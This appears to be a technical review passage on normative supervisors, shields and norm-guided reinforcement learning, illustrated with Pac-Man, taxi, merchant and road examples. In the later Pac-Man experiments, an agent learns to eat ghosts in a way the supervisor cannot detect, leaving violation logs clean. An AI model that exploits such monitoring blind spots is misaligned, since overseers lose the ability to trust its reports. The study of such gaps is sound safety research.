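If the prover forbids every action, a "lesser evil" routine takes over. For each action in turn, the routine adds an obligation to take that action to the facts and runs the prover again. An obligation to go north, treated as a fact, defeats every rule against going north. The routine then computes

score = rules applied − rules defeated

and keeps the actions with the highest score. If several tie, the policy chooses among them. The inspiration was an "economy principle" that Kumārila, an Indian philosopher of the seventh century, discussed in connection with conflicting commands in the Vedas: prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

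The routine gives every rule the same weight, however serious its subject. A designer can get round this by writing an important rule twice. When Neufeld added a second ban on eating the blue ghost, the number of blue ghosts Pac-Man ate over 1,000 games fell from 23 to 2, while the number of orange ghosts rose from 20 to 34. But an accidental duplicate in a long rulebook can also change what the agent does in an emergency.

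The routine can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In one recorded state, every available action broke the ban, so the routine kept them all. When Neufeld added a rule that Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, the routine kept only "stop" in that state.

Neufeld could not prove that this scoring always finds the action with the fewest violations. A second version of the supervisor therefore counts violations directly, using the newer definition of a violation. It has to run the prover once for every available action at every step, whereas the original needs a single run unless nothing is lawful. In return it guarantees the minimum, and the two cases merge into one formula, which Neufeld's 2024 paper gives as

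A_N(s) = argmin |viol(s, a)|, for a in A(s)

Here |viol(s, a)| is the number of violations that result from taking action a in state s. If at least one action is lawful, the minimum is zero, so only lawful actions pass the filter.

### The vegan Pac-Man tests

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of tests. The maze measured 20 by 11 cells and held 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that moved at random. The agent earned 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a scared ghost and 500 for winning, and lost 1 point each time step. The highest possible score was 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

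The experiment used two policies, each trained for 250 games with no norms. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "safe" policy learned to avoid all ghosts, because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. Each policy then played 1,000 games with the supervisor and 1,000 without.

| Policy | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
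|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | off | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| Hungry | on | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Safe | off | 90.5% | 1,208.1 | 0.067 |
| Safe | on | 91.4% | 1,216.7 | 0.020 |

With the supervisor on, the hungry policy ate over 97% fewer ghosts and won about as often. Its average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which came from the ghosts it no longer ate. The rest must come from extra time steps or from food left over in lost games. Noothigattu and colleagues, who introduced the vegan game in 2019, had trained the ban into their agent and reported 0.03 ghosts eaten per game and an average score of 1,268.5 over 100 games. On this task, adding a filter after training worked roughly as well as training the agent to follow the ban.

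In the first tests in 2021, which ran for only 100 games each, the supervised hungry policy ate no ghosts and seemed fully compliant. Over 1,000 games, it ate 43. The supervisor saves a report whenever it finds no lawful action, and Neufeld used these reports to confirm that every ghost eaten in the vegan tests was a case of normative deadlock. In almost every case, Pac-Man was in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost approaching from each side. In one case across 2,000 games, a ghost had cornered it in a dead end.

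Neufeld and colleagues also proved that no other kind of normative deadlock can occur in this game. Pac-Man can always stop or move in at least one direction, and two ghosts cannot block every exit where there are three or more. The proof assumes that each ghost blocks only one exit, which is true in corridors one cell wide but would not be in open space.

So the supervisor blocked every avoidable violation it could recognise. However, in 100 games of a "vegetarian" version, in which only the blue ghost was protected, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost and no violation was reported. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the ghost became scared only after the supervisor had approved the move. A log with no violations therefore shows that the agent broke no norm the supervisor could detect, but the agent may still have done harm.

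The researchers then added a norm that kept Pac-Man out of the risky cells when a ghost was near, and in the next 100 games Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. But a better-trained policy ate none in 1,000 games even without the new norm. One reason may be that it had learned not to enter the dead end, which contained no food. How often a supervised agent gets into trouble depends on both the norms and where its policy takes it.

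Two further tests show how strictly the supervisor puts norms before winning. When a norm barred Pac-Man from whole regions of the maze, including some with food it needed to win, Pac-Man obeyed and lost every game. When the norm barred it only from the cells with power pellets, it could still win but did so in just 13.9% of games, partly because its policy kept steering it towards those cells.

### The case for keeping norms and policy apart

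Deleting a single rule changed the vegan Pac-Man into a vegetarian one. Without retraining, the hungry policy then ate 0.79 orange ghosts per game and no blue ones. Similarly, the operator of a fleet of driverless cars could load a new traffic law overnight, or switch rulebooks at a border, without changing a driving policy that engineers have spent months testing.

The norms can also depend on past events, because the supervisor can store facts between steps. Neufeld and colleagues tried an "all-or-nothing" rule under which the first violation lifts the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game. Pac-Man broke the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, many of them after the ban ended.

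A second advantage is that people can read the reasons for each verdict. In one of Neufeld's examples, on a smaller maze, the norm base contained no ban on eating ghosts, only a duty to be benevolent. Counts-as rules added that whoever eats a person is not benevolent, and that eating a ghost counts as eating a person. Pac-Man therefore avoided eating ghosts, and when the supervisor blocked a move north, an engineer could trace the decision back to benevolence one rule at a time. Each violation report records the positions of the characters, the available actions and the ones the lesser-evil routine kept. An investigator can feed the state back into the supervisor and see which rules applied. By contrast, the Q-values of an agent trained on penalties may show that an action is bad, but not which norm it would break. The supervisor's explanations show why an action was lawful, but not why the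 policy preferred it to the other lawful ones.

The policy can also remain a black box. The supervisor needs only a list of possible actions and a policy that can choose from a shorter list. Unlike a shield, it needs no model of how the surroundings will respond. Neufeld and colleagues attached it to the hungry policy, the safe policy and an agent that moved at random. A carmaker could therefore buy its driving policy from a supplier that keeps the details secret, and a regulator could still examine the norms.

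Perhaps the best argument for keeping the supervisor separate from the learned policy is that compliance does not depend on how well the agent has learned. Penalties during training make violations less likely, but a policy can still choose the wrong action in an unfamiliar situation. If the supervisor's facts and rules are correct, an agent that has a lawful action will take one, whatever its Q-values. Meeting that condition takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write every rule that connects an abstract norm with a concrete action.

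The checks also take time. On a laptop, with theories that rarely exceeded 50 rules, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. The lesser-evil routine averaged 45.6 milliseconds and took up to 114. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre and a half in that time. The supervisor is slowest when no lawful action is left, which on a road may be when a quick reaction matters most.

### Replacing the prover with a table

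Many of these checks are redundant, because if two situations have the same labels, the same norms apply and the same actions violate them. Neufeld's 2024 paper therefore computes all the answers in advance and stores them in a table called a normative filter. An algorithm pairs every combination of the labels that occur in the norms with every action, runs the prover once for each pair, and records the number of violations. While the agent runs, the supervisor only looks up the current labels and keeps the actions with the fewest violations.

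Neufeld measured the time saved in the merchant game, with the supervisor judging actions during training. The 3,000 training games took 4,542 milliseconds with the prover and 21 milliseconds with the table, plus 484 milliseconds to build the table.

As with the translation into temporal logic, the work doubles with each additional label. With 20 labels and five actions, the algorithm would run the prover about 5.2 million times, which would take an hour and a half at the average speed in the Pac-Man tests. With 30 labels it would take more than two months. Designers can reduce this work by leaving out combinations of labels that never occur and by choosing compact labels, such as "scared ghost within reach to the north" instead of a separate label for every cell of the maze.

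The algorithm computes the filter in advance, but unlike a shield, the filter contains only a verdict on each immediate action and no information about where that action leads. It also stores numbers without reasons, so an explanation requires another run of the prover. Neufeld suggests restarting the prover only when a violation occurs, to produce the report. If the norms change, an engineer has to rebuild the filter but doesn't have to retrain the policy.

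### The Normative Narrator

The most recent version of the design is Neufeld and van Berkel's Normative Narrator (2026). It keeps the same filter but replaces the original prover with deolingo, the answer set program for obligations. It also adds a way to break ties and gives fuller explanations.

In their demonstration, a simulated taxi is driving in a hurricane when its passenger asks to go east to a hotel. The taxi drives west instead. It has duties to take the passenger to the hotel and to reach safety, and the shelter is to the west. Their full set of norms suspends the duty to the passenger in an emergency, but they removed that exception here to create a conflict. West, east and north tie for the fewest violations, so counting alone would have let the policy continue to the hotel. The narrator therefore compares the values behind the violated norms. Only "west" remains, because the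 designers ranked safety above duty.

If the passenger asks why the taxi went west instead of east, the narrator prints an answer in two parts. The first lists the facts, the obligations and the number of violations for each action. The second traces the rules that applied and explains why the alternatives were rejected. In this case, going east would serve duty but work against safety, which ranks higher.

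Neufeld and van Berkel also measured the taxi's performance over 100 episodes after 2 million steps of training. The table shows the average number of violations per episode.

| Measure | Narrator off | Narrator on |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations of the duty to be at safety | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations of the duty to head to safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Violations of the duty to be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
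| Violations of the duty to head to the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The narrator eliminated violations of the two duties to head somewhere, because the taxi can fulfil them with its next move. A filter on single moves cannot prevent the other violations, because no single move can take a distant taxi to a shelter or a hotel.

Neufeld and van Berkel say the taxi missed deliveries because it sometimes waited so long at a safe place that the time limit ended the episode before it could pick up or drop off its passenger. This doesn't obviously explain why the taxi broke the duty to be at the destination more than twice as often, because in the norms they tested an emergency suspends that duty. Longer rides outside the emergency would explain it, but Neufeld and van Berkel give no breakdown that could show whether these occurred.

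They also do not report whether they had trained the taxi using the narrator's other mode, which punishes violations during training. If they had not, the fall from 98% to 55% shows the effect of filtering a policy that never learned the norms. If they had, the result is more worrying, because the policy had a chance to adapt.

In either case, 98% is too high a standard, because a taxi that takes shelter from a hurricane should miss some deliveries. The test did not include a taxi that planned its trips around the norms, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from obeying the norms at all and how much came from applying them one move at a time.

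## How filtering causes detours, standstills and unavoidable violations

The formula for Q-values shows why filtering one move at a time can make an agent perform worse. Suppose action a always takes the agent from state s to state s′ and brings reward r. An agent that trains without norms learns the value

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), for a′ in A(s′)

When the agent runs, the supervisor shrinks the set of available actions, A(s), to the lawful ones, A_N(s), but the set inside the formula stays as it was. An agent that will have a supervisor at every later step needs different values:

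Q_N(s, a) = r + γ max Q_N(s′, a′), for a′ in A_N(s′)

The central fault of a filtered policy is that it ranks its lawful actions by Q-values computed as if the forbidden actions would be available later. Neufeld's dissertation describes this as training an agent in one Markov decision process and deploying it in another.

The old values can be too high but never too low, because A_N(s′) is a subset of A(s′). The error tends to be largest for actions that lead towards a forbidden shortcut, so a filtered policy often heads for places where the supervisor will stop it. If the error were the same for every action, the ranking would still be right and the filter would do no harm.

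### The private road

The following version of Neufeld's private-road example is constructed, with invented travel times, so that readers can check each outcome by hand.

The car starts at S. One route leads to junction a (2 minutes), then to junction b (2 minutes), and then along a private road to the goal (1 minute), for a total of 5 minutes. A public route runs directly from S to the goal and takes 8 minutes. All the roads are two-way, and the supervisor forbids the private one. Only time matters here, so each value in the table is the estimated number of minutes to the goal, and the policy takes the action with the lowest estimate.

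| Place | Action | Estimate learned without the norm | True time under the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | drive to a | 5 | 12 |
| S | take the public route | 8 | 8 |
| a | drive to b | 3 | 14 |
| a | return to S | 7 | 10 |
| b | take the private road | 1 | forbidden |
| b | return to a | 5 | 12 |
| b | wait one minute | 2 | 13 |

The old estimate for returning from a to S, for instance, is 2 minutes for the drive plus the 5 minutes that the trip from S would take if the private road were open. The estimate for the public route is correct. The two worst estimates are for driving to b and for waiting there, and each is 11 minutes too low.

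A car that plans with the norm compares 12 minutes with 8 at S, takes the public route and arrives after 8 minutes.

Now suppose the car has a route planner that receives information about the ban only at b and then replans. The car has already driven 4 minutes, and it needs 4 more to return to S and 8 on the public route, for a total of 16. This is the detour in Neufeld's story. It is fairly mild because the planner corrects all its estimates as soon as it receives the information. A filtered policy has only its stored Q-values, which don't change when an action is deleted.

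A car that follows a filtered policy and cannot wait can end up in a livelock. At S it drives to a because that option has the lower estimate (5 against 8), and at a it continues to b for the same reason (3 against 7). At b the supervisor removes the private road, so the car can only return to a. The estimates at a are still 3 and 7, so the car drives to b again and keeps moving between the two junctions forever.

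If the car may also wait for a minute at a time, it gets stuck in a different way. At b, the policy's estimate is 2 minutes for waiting (one for the wait and one for the private road afterwards) and 5 minutes for turning back, so the car waits. A minute later the supervisor removes the private road again, the estimates are the same, and the car waits again. This repeats forever. It is a standstill and not a traffic deadlock, because no other vehicle is waiting for the car.

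The car breaks no norm in any of these four cases, so an inspector who read only the violation log would rate its performance as perfect in all four, even though it never arrives in two of them.

Neufeld saw a similar standstill in the Pac-Man tests where the power pellets' cells were off limits, a ban that cut the share of games won to 13.9%. According to Neufeld's dissertation, the supervisor sometimes removed the policy's highest-ranked move, and the second choice was "stop". Pac-Man then stayed where it was until the game changed enough that the policy ranked another move higher, or until a ghost ate it. The ban also created eight more places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man, so standstills account for only part of the lost games.

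### The one-way version

If we apply the one-way variant from Neufeld's 2024 paper to the constructed example, the car can drive from S to a and from a to b, but may not drive back. If it also cannot wait, it reaches a normative deadlock at b, although it had a lawful 8-minute route when it set off.

Trespassing and reversing each break one norm, so a supervisor that counts violations allows both. The car then chooses between them using its policy's old estimates of 1 minute for trespassing and 5 minutes for reversing. It takes the private road and arrives after 5 minutes, as it would have without a supervisor.

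If the car may lawfully stop at b, it is not in a normative deadlock, because waiting breaks no rule. But it can never lawfully leave b. Even a planner that gets correct information at b cannot find a lawful route to the goal, because S was the last place that had one.

### The small Pac-Man experiment

Neufeld's 2022 paper compared agents with and without a filter on a Pac-Man game small enough to store a separate Q-value for each action in each state. The 5 by 3 grid held Pac-Man, one ghost that moved at random, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. Winning added 500 points, eating the scared ghost added 200, losing subtracted 500, and each time step subtracted 1. The norm was the duty of benevolence, which again amounted to a ban on eating the ghost.

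Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. One learned only to score points. The others were also trained to comply with the norm, in two variants that produced identical results. Each agent played the test games both with and without the supervisor.

| Norms in training | Filter in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
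| no | on | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| yes | off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| yes | on | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

With the filter alone, the agent complied perfectly but lost more than half its games, and its average score fell by about 416 points. It had been eating 0.851 ghosts per game at 200 points each, so giving up this forbidden source of points accounts for about 170 of the drop. More than half of the drop, about 219 points, came from winning fewer games, because a win is worth 1,000 points more than a defeat.

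The last row supports this reading. The norm-trained agent faced the same ban and the same supervisor but won 86.3% of its games. The gap of almost 40 percentage points must come from what the two agents had learned, because nothing else differed. The norm-trained agent ate one ghost, in an accident at the power pellet like the one in the vegetarian tests. Without the filter, it ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, which is why Neufeld recommends combining norm training with the filter.

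The experiment is early and very small, with fifteen cells, one ghost and in effect one prohibition, and Neufeld gives no range of results over repeated training runs. The size of the loss doesn't carry over to other settings. In the larger maze, the filter hardly changed the share of games won. The dissertation suggests that the small grid has few safe places, so an agent restricted by the filter has more chances to make a fatal move.

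Norm training did reduce violations in the larger maze. With the filter on, the norm-trained agent ate 21 ghosts in 1,000 games, about half as many as the agent trained without norms. Neufeld attributes this to the norm-trained agent learning to avoid some situations where it would have to eat a ghost, whereas a filter can only react once the agent is in one.

### A supervisor that looks ahead

A defender of supervisors could reply that this argument applies only to supervisors that don't look ahead. Adam and Eiter likewise criticize Neufeld's design for not accounting for violations by future actions. A supervisor with a model of the surroundings could foresee the trouble at b and stop the car at S.

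Shields do this for violations. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a supervisor must avoid every state from which braking would come too late. A program finds those states in advance:

1. Mark every state in which the agent is breaking a norm.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
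3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In the remaining states, block every action that could lead to a marked one.

The program treats this as a game against the surroundings, assuming that other road users may make any move the model allows, including the worst one. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls the unmarked states "winning" because from each of them the agent has some way to stay safe whatever happens. To leave the agent as much freedom as possible, the shield in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) treats an action as safe if at least one winning strategy contains it.

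In the one-way example without waiting, trespassing and illegal reversing are violations, so step 1 marks the private road and any stretch on which the car is reversing. Both actions at b lead to a marked state, so step 2 marks b. At a the car can only drive to b or reverse, so the next round marks a. S stays unmarked because the public route is still available. The shield therefore blocks the turn towards a, which removes the normative deadlock without retraining the policy, and the car arrives lawfully after 8 minutes.

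On two-way roads, the same shield works no better than the plain filter. The car can lawfully drive back and forth between a and b, so it can avoid a violation from either junction. The shield therefore blocks only the private road, as the filter did, and the car still shuttles or stands still. On the one-way road with waiting allowed, b is also safe, because the car can stay there indefinitely without trespassing.

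### Keeping the goal within reach

Control engineers have studied a stricter condition since the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), survey a theory of supervisors for factories, computer networks and traffic. The system produces events, such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown", and the designer marks the states that represent a completed task. They call a system nonblocking if, whatever events have occurred, it can still reach a completed task. For example, a machine that can be idle, working or broken down is nonblocking because it can always be repaired and become idle again. If repair were impossible, the machine would be blocking.

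*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) lists two requirements for such a supervisor. It may never disable events outside its control, such as a breakdown or another driver's move, and a marked state must remain reachable from every state the system can reach. The computation resembles that of a shield but removes more states. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) describes how the program repeatedly deletes states from which no marked state is reachable or an uncontrollable event could break the specification, until there are no more to delete.

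Suppose the task is complete when the car reaches the goal. On the one-way road with waiting allowed, no lawful sequence of moves leads from a or b to the goal, so the program deletes both junctions and the supervisor blocks the turn towards a. The car then takes the public route, which the shield could not make it do.

On two-way roads, though, even this supervisor changes nothing. From b, the car can lawfully drive back through a to S and take the public route, so the goal is always reachable, but under the filtered policy the car never goes there.

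Classical supervisory control theory gives the supervisor no way to make the car go. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) explains that a classical supervisor only enables and disables events, and the controlled system chooses among those still enabled. The paper extends the theory so that a supervisor can force certain events. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) discusses another approach, in which the supervisor leaves at most one controllable event enabled in each state. Either method could send the car down the public route, but the supervisor would have to plan the whole trip itself, leaving the policy little to decide.

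A designer also cannot get the nonblocking condition by adding a formula of linear temporal logic to a shield. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, note that a closely related requirement is not a property of single courses of events. In the road example, every trip possible on the one-way road, including the one in which the car drives to b and waits for ever, is also possible on the two-way road. Any formula that holds for all trips on the two-way road therefore holds for all trips on the one-way road too. But the goal always remains reachable only on the two-way road, so no such formula can express the nonblocking condition.

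### What looking ahead requires

Unlike a plain filter, a shield or a nonblocking supervisor needs a model of what can happen next. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the model can be coarse as long as it is conservative, meaning it includes everything the real surroundings might do. This is enough for a shield, because extra possibilities only make the agent more careful. For a nonblocking supervisor, however, extra possibilities can make an unreachable goal look reachable. If the model allows a gate at the end of the one-way street to open, but the real gate never does, the supervisor lets the car in because the goal looks reachable from b.

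In a simulation, a program can produce the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates one from a grid world with a single command, then computes the risk of every action in every state. In one test, the agent could slip into lava. The designers capped the acceptable risk at 1% or 0.1%, and the shield kept the agent at a distance from the lava that depended on this threshold. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations, while an unshielded agent broke the safety rule throughout training. For a real street, somebody has to build and check the model, because there is no source code to generate it from.

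Shields also become harder to compute as the model grows. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, the computation increases in proportion to the number of states, but Ramadge and Wonham warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Ten vehicles that can each be in one of 100 positions have 10²⁰ joint positions. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out everything irrelevant to the safety rule.

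The norms must be fixed before the computation starts. If the owner of the private road opens it at weekends, a shield has to be recomputed, whereas a plain filter needs one new rule. The agent must also be able to keep the norms. If a road closure takes effect when the car is already in the one-way street, the car is in a marked state, and the four steps do not determine which violation it should choose.

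A shield can also be too cautious. In the large Pac-Man maze, two scared ghosts might trap Pac-Man in many places if they made the worst possible moves for him. A shield designed for that worst case could end up forbidding the power pellets altogether, and the filtered agent lost most of its games because of that ban. A risk threshold like the one in the lava test avoids this problem by allowing a few violations.

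### Separation and short sight

None of these supervisors helps the car on two-way roads, because the problem there is in the estimates. Switching the supervisor on during training fixes this, because the agent then learns the values Q_N instead of Q. Alshiekh and colleagues do this with their shield, and Neufeld tried it with the plain filter. The table shows what happens in each of the four versions of the constructed example.

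| Road from S to b | Waiting allowed | Plain filter | Shield | Nonblocking supervisor | Plain filter, also on in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-way | no | shuttles for ever | shuttles for ever | shuttles for ever | 8 minutes |
| two-way | yes | stands still for ever | stands still for ever | stands still for ever | 8 minutes |
| one-way | no | trespasses | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | trespasses |
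| one-way | yes | stands still for ever | stands still for ever | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |

The livelock and the standstill on two-way roads come entirely from separation, since joint training prevents them and looking ahead does not. The shuttling car would free itself without a new training course if it kept correcting its estimates as it drove, with a learning rate of 1 and counting only the actions that the supervisor allows. It would then arrive after 20 or 24 minutes, depending on how it broke ties at a.

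The normative deadlock in the third row arises because the supervisor does not look ahead. Training with the plain filter switched on makes the agent's behaviour worse in one respect, because the agent now plans to trespass. At b the filter finds no lawful action and lets the car trespass, so the agent learns that the one-way street leads to the goal in 5 minutes, compared with 8 on the public route. It drives into the normative deadlock because the filter permits trespassing there but forbids it elsewhere. To prevent this, the supervisor has to look ahead, or the training has to penalise the violation itself.

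In the last row, the car is stuck because it entered the street on a false estimate and the supervisor had no warning that the street had no lawful exit. Correcting either fault would have kept the car from getting stuck.

Neufeld's tests fit this division. In the small grid, using the filter in training as well as in the test raised the share of games won from 46.6% to 80.5%, and the average score from 25 to 417. The filter was as short-sighted as before, so training the agent without it had caused most of the poor performance. But the agent ate 138 ghosts in 1,000 games with no violations reported. It had learned to reach the power pellet at the same moment as the ghost, which earned 200 points and which the supervisor could not detect. When Neufeld put the power pellet's cell off limits, the agent ate no ghosts and still won 81.2% of its games.

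In the large maze, where ghosts can trap Pac-Man, training with the filter on made almost no difference. The agent ate 42 ghosts in 1,000 games when trained with the filter and 43 when trained without it. As on the one-way road, the filter allowed a violation whenever no lawful action was left, and the agent still earned points for eating the ghost.

A mismatch also arises when the filter is removed after training. Neufeld trained the agent in the small grid with the filter and then removed it. The agent won 54.8% of 1,000 games and ate 478 ghosts. It had never tried the forbidden moves in training, so their Q-values were still at the starting value of 0. Wherever all the lawful moves had negative values, a forbidden move had the highest value.

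A shield that is active both during and after training produces the 8-minute trip in all four versions of the road example. However, it loses much of the plain filter's appeal, because a change in the norms requires a new shield and new training. Cars with a plain filter can obey a new law at once, but they will choose routes using Q-values based on the old law until someone retrains them.

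## Training the agent with the norms as an objective

In the one-way version of the constructed road example, a car trained with the plain filter on still drives into the street and trespasses, because it receives no penalty for trespassing. Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, adds a penalty for every violation during training. Training propagates this penalty back to the earlier choices that led to the violation, just as it does the reward for arriving.

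A designer who punishes an agent for violations has to decide when to do so and how severely. Researchers had mostly made both decisions by hand, assigning numbers to events they considered praiseworthy or wrong. This is feasible for a speed limit, but in a rulebook with exceptions and counts-as rules, finding out whether an action is a violation may take a derivation. Neufeld therefore uses the supervisor's theorem prover to decide when to punish the agent, and arranges the agent's objectives so that the severity makes no difference.

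### Two rewards and an order between them

The agent keeps the reward for its task. After each action, it also receives a second reward that depends only on the norms:

R_norm(s, a) = −1 if action a breaks at least one norm in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns a separate Q-function from each reward. Q_task(s, a) estimates the future task rewards, and Q_norm(s, a) estimates the future punishments. Q_norm is 0 if the agent can take action a and stay lawful from then on, and negative if nothing it does later can rule out a violation.

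The agent then chooses in two steps:

1. Keep the actions that are best for the norms: A₁(s) = argmax Q_norm(s, a), for a in A(s).
2. Among these, take the one that is best for the task: π(s) ∈ argmax Q_task(s, a), for a in A₁(s).

This is a lexicographic choice. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

On the one-way street without waiting, the car compares these values at S. Each minute costs 1, and the discount factor is 1.

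| Action at S | Q_norm | Q_task |
|---|---|---|
| drive to a | −1 | −5 |
| take the public route | 0 | −8 |

The route through a is faster but ends in at least one violation, so the car discards it in step 1. It takes the public route without any supervisor on board.

On two-way roads, Q_norm is 0 for both actions, because a car that reaches the private road can lawfully drive back. The decision falls to Q_task, and here an implementer can easily make a mistake. The ordinary Q-learning rule updates Q_task with the highest task value in the next state, even if the action with that value is forbidden. Driving to a then looks like a five-minute trip again, and the car shuttles or stands still just as it did under the filter. The update should use the action that the two-step rule would choose in the next state:

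Q_task(s, a) ← Q_task(s, a) + α(r + γ Q_task(s′, π(s′)) − Q_task(s, a))

With this rule, the car takes the 8-minute route in all four versions of the example.

### Why the size of the penalty can be irrelevant

Suppose one designer sets the penalty at −1 and another sets it at −100. For any policy, the second designer's expected total of punishments is exactly 100 times the first's. Multiplying every total by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the best one. Neufeld's theorem states this for any two negative penalties p and q. If V_p(s) is a policy's expected total of punishments from state s under penalty p, then

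V_p(s) = (p/q) V_q(s)

and a policy that is best for the norms under one penalty is best under the other. The theorem assumes that every violation carries the same penalty.

The more common approach is to subtract a penalty from the task reward and learn a single Q-function. The size of the penalty then determines what the agent does. At the red light in the first example, driving straight through was worth 19 and turning right 16. The table shows the Q-values of the best policy with a penalty of 2 or 4 points for running the light.

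| Action at the red light | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 17 | 15 |
| Turn right | 16 | 16 |
| Wait one step | 16.5 | 15.75 |

With a penalty of 2, the car runs the light, and with a penalty of 4 it turns right. Its choice changes at 3, the difference in steps between the two routes. But if the light were stuck on red and the side road took ten steps instead of four, the penalty would have to exceed 9. If a designer had set the penalty to 4 for the original junction, the car would run the light at this one.

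A large enough penalty always exists in a decision process with finitely many states and actions. Neufeld cites this result from Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who also describe an algorithm for finding a suitable weight. In the small Pac-Man game, the weighted agent and the lexicographic agent learned the same policy.

In the larger maze, the lexicographic agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break a norm. Ghosts move at random there, so almost any route can end in a violation, and the agent considers the task only when two actions are exactly equal under the norms. The weighted agent, by contrast, could accept a small risk. It won 91.9% of its games without a supervisor and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 for the agent that trained without norms and played under the filter.

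A designer can soften the strict order with a threshold. In the general method that Neufeld adapted, the agent replaces Q_norm with min(Q_norm, C) before comparing actions. Neufeld sets C at 0, which changes nothing because Q_norm is never positive. If C were −0.1, all actions with a Q_norm of −0.1 or better would count as equally good, and the agent would choose between them by their value for the task. Alcaraz also suggests a tolerance margin for settings with chance events. Adding a tolerance makes the size of the penalty matter again, because a threshold of −0.1 allows a ten per cent risk of one immediate violation if the penalty is −1, but only a one per cent risk if it is −10.

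### The merchant who fights

Neufeld's 2022 paper predicted that this kind of training would fail on contrary-to-duty obligations, and the 2024 paper demonstrated the failure in the Travelling Merchant game. The merchant earns rewards for extracting wood and ore, picking them up and delivering them to the market. Every move has to bring it closer to the market.

When bandits attack, the merchant can fight, which ends the attack and saves its goods. It can unload its goods, which ends the attack but leaves it with nothing to sell. Or it can try to escape, which often fails.

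The norms again require the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas and to negotiate when attacked, which it does by unloading. A merchant that follows them as well as it can unloads in the first dangerous area, which it cannot avoid, and goes around the second, even though going through the second would earn more.

The trained merchant took the right path because it had learned that going through the second dangerous area would lead to a needless violation. But it fought in the first dangerous area.

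| Action under attack | Norms broken | R_norm | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | stay out of danger; negotiate | −1 | kept |
| Unload | stay out of danger | −1 | lost |

The merchant was already in a dangerous area, so every action broke at least one norm and received the same punishment. Q_norm was therefore equal for fighting and unloading, and the merchant chose by Q_task, which favoured fighting because a merchant that fights has more to sell. The duty to negotiate had no effect on its behaviour.

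The flaw appears when the violation that triggered a contrary-to-duty obligation is still going on when the agent must fulfil that obligation. It doesn't appear when a driver who has caused a collision must stop at the scene. The driver commits no further violation by stopping, so stopping earns 0 and driving off earns −1, and the agent easily learns to stop.

An obvious repair is to punish the agent once for each norm it breaks, so that fighting earns −2. Neufeld considers graded penalties reasonable for simple cases, but they bring back the problem of choosing sizes, and in a complex normative system it becomes hard to predict how the agent will respond to them. The 2024 paper instead leaves the punishment at −1 and adds a count of violations as a tie-breaker:

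1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_norm.
2. Among these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms now: argmin |viol(s, a)|.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest Q_task.

Unloading breaks one norm and fighting breaks two, so the retrained merchant unloaded and then went round the second area. The derivation that determines the punishment also shows how many norms the action breaks, so counting them requires no extra run of the prover.

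### Breaking a norm now to avoid breaking more later

Neufeld could have put the count of present violations first. The agent would then have behaved as if it had the filter on board, always taking a lawful action if there was one, even if that action led to worse trouble. Putting Q_norm first makes the agent minimise a quantity that covers the whole future, the expected non-compliance count:

ENCC(π) = E[v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …]

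Here v₀ is 1 if the agent's first step under policy π breaks at least one norm and 0 if it doesn't, and v₁, v₂ and so on are defined the same way for later steps. This is the expected total of punishments with the sign reversed, so a policy that is best for Q_norm has the lowest possible count. Neufeld proved that the three-step rule achieves this minimum.

To show the effect, Neufeld added two further dangerous areas to the merchant's map. After the unavoidable area, the merchant could either enter one more dangerous area and meet no others, or go round it and have to pass through two later. The trained merchant entered the area, although it had a lawful alternative at that moment. It also negotiated each time bandits attacked. A filter would have made it go round and then pass through both later areas.

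Because of the discount factor, the result also depends on when the later violations would occur. Suppose crossing a dangerous area puts the merchant in violation for one step, and γ is 0.9. Entering the area now adds 1 to the discounted count. Going round it and crossing two others 5 and 8 steps from now would add 0.59 + 0.43 = 1.02, so the merchant enters now. If those two areas were each one step further away, they would add only 0.53 + 0.39 = 0.92, and the merchant would go round, breaking the norm twice instead of once. A designer who wants the agent to minimise violations over a long trip therefore needs a discount factor very close to 1.

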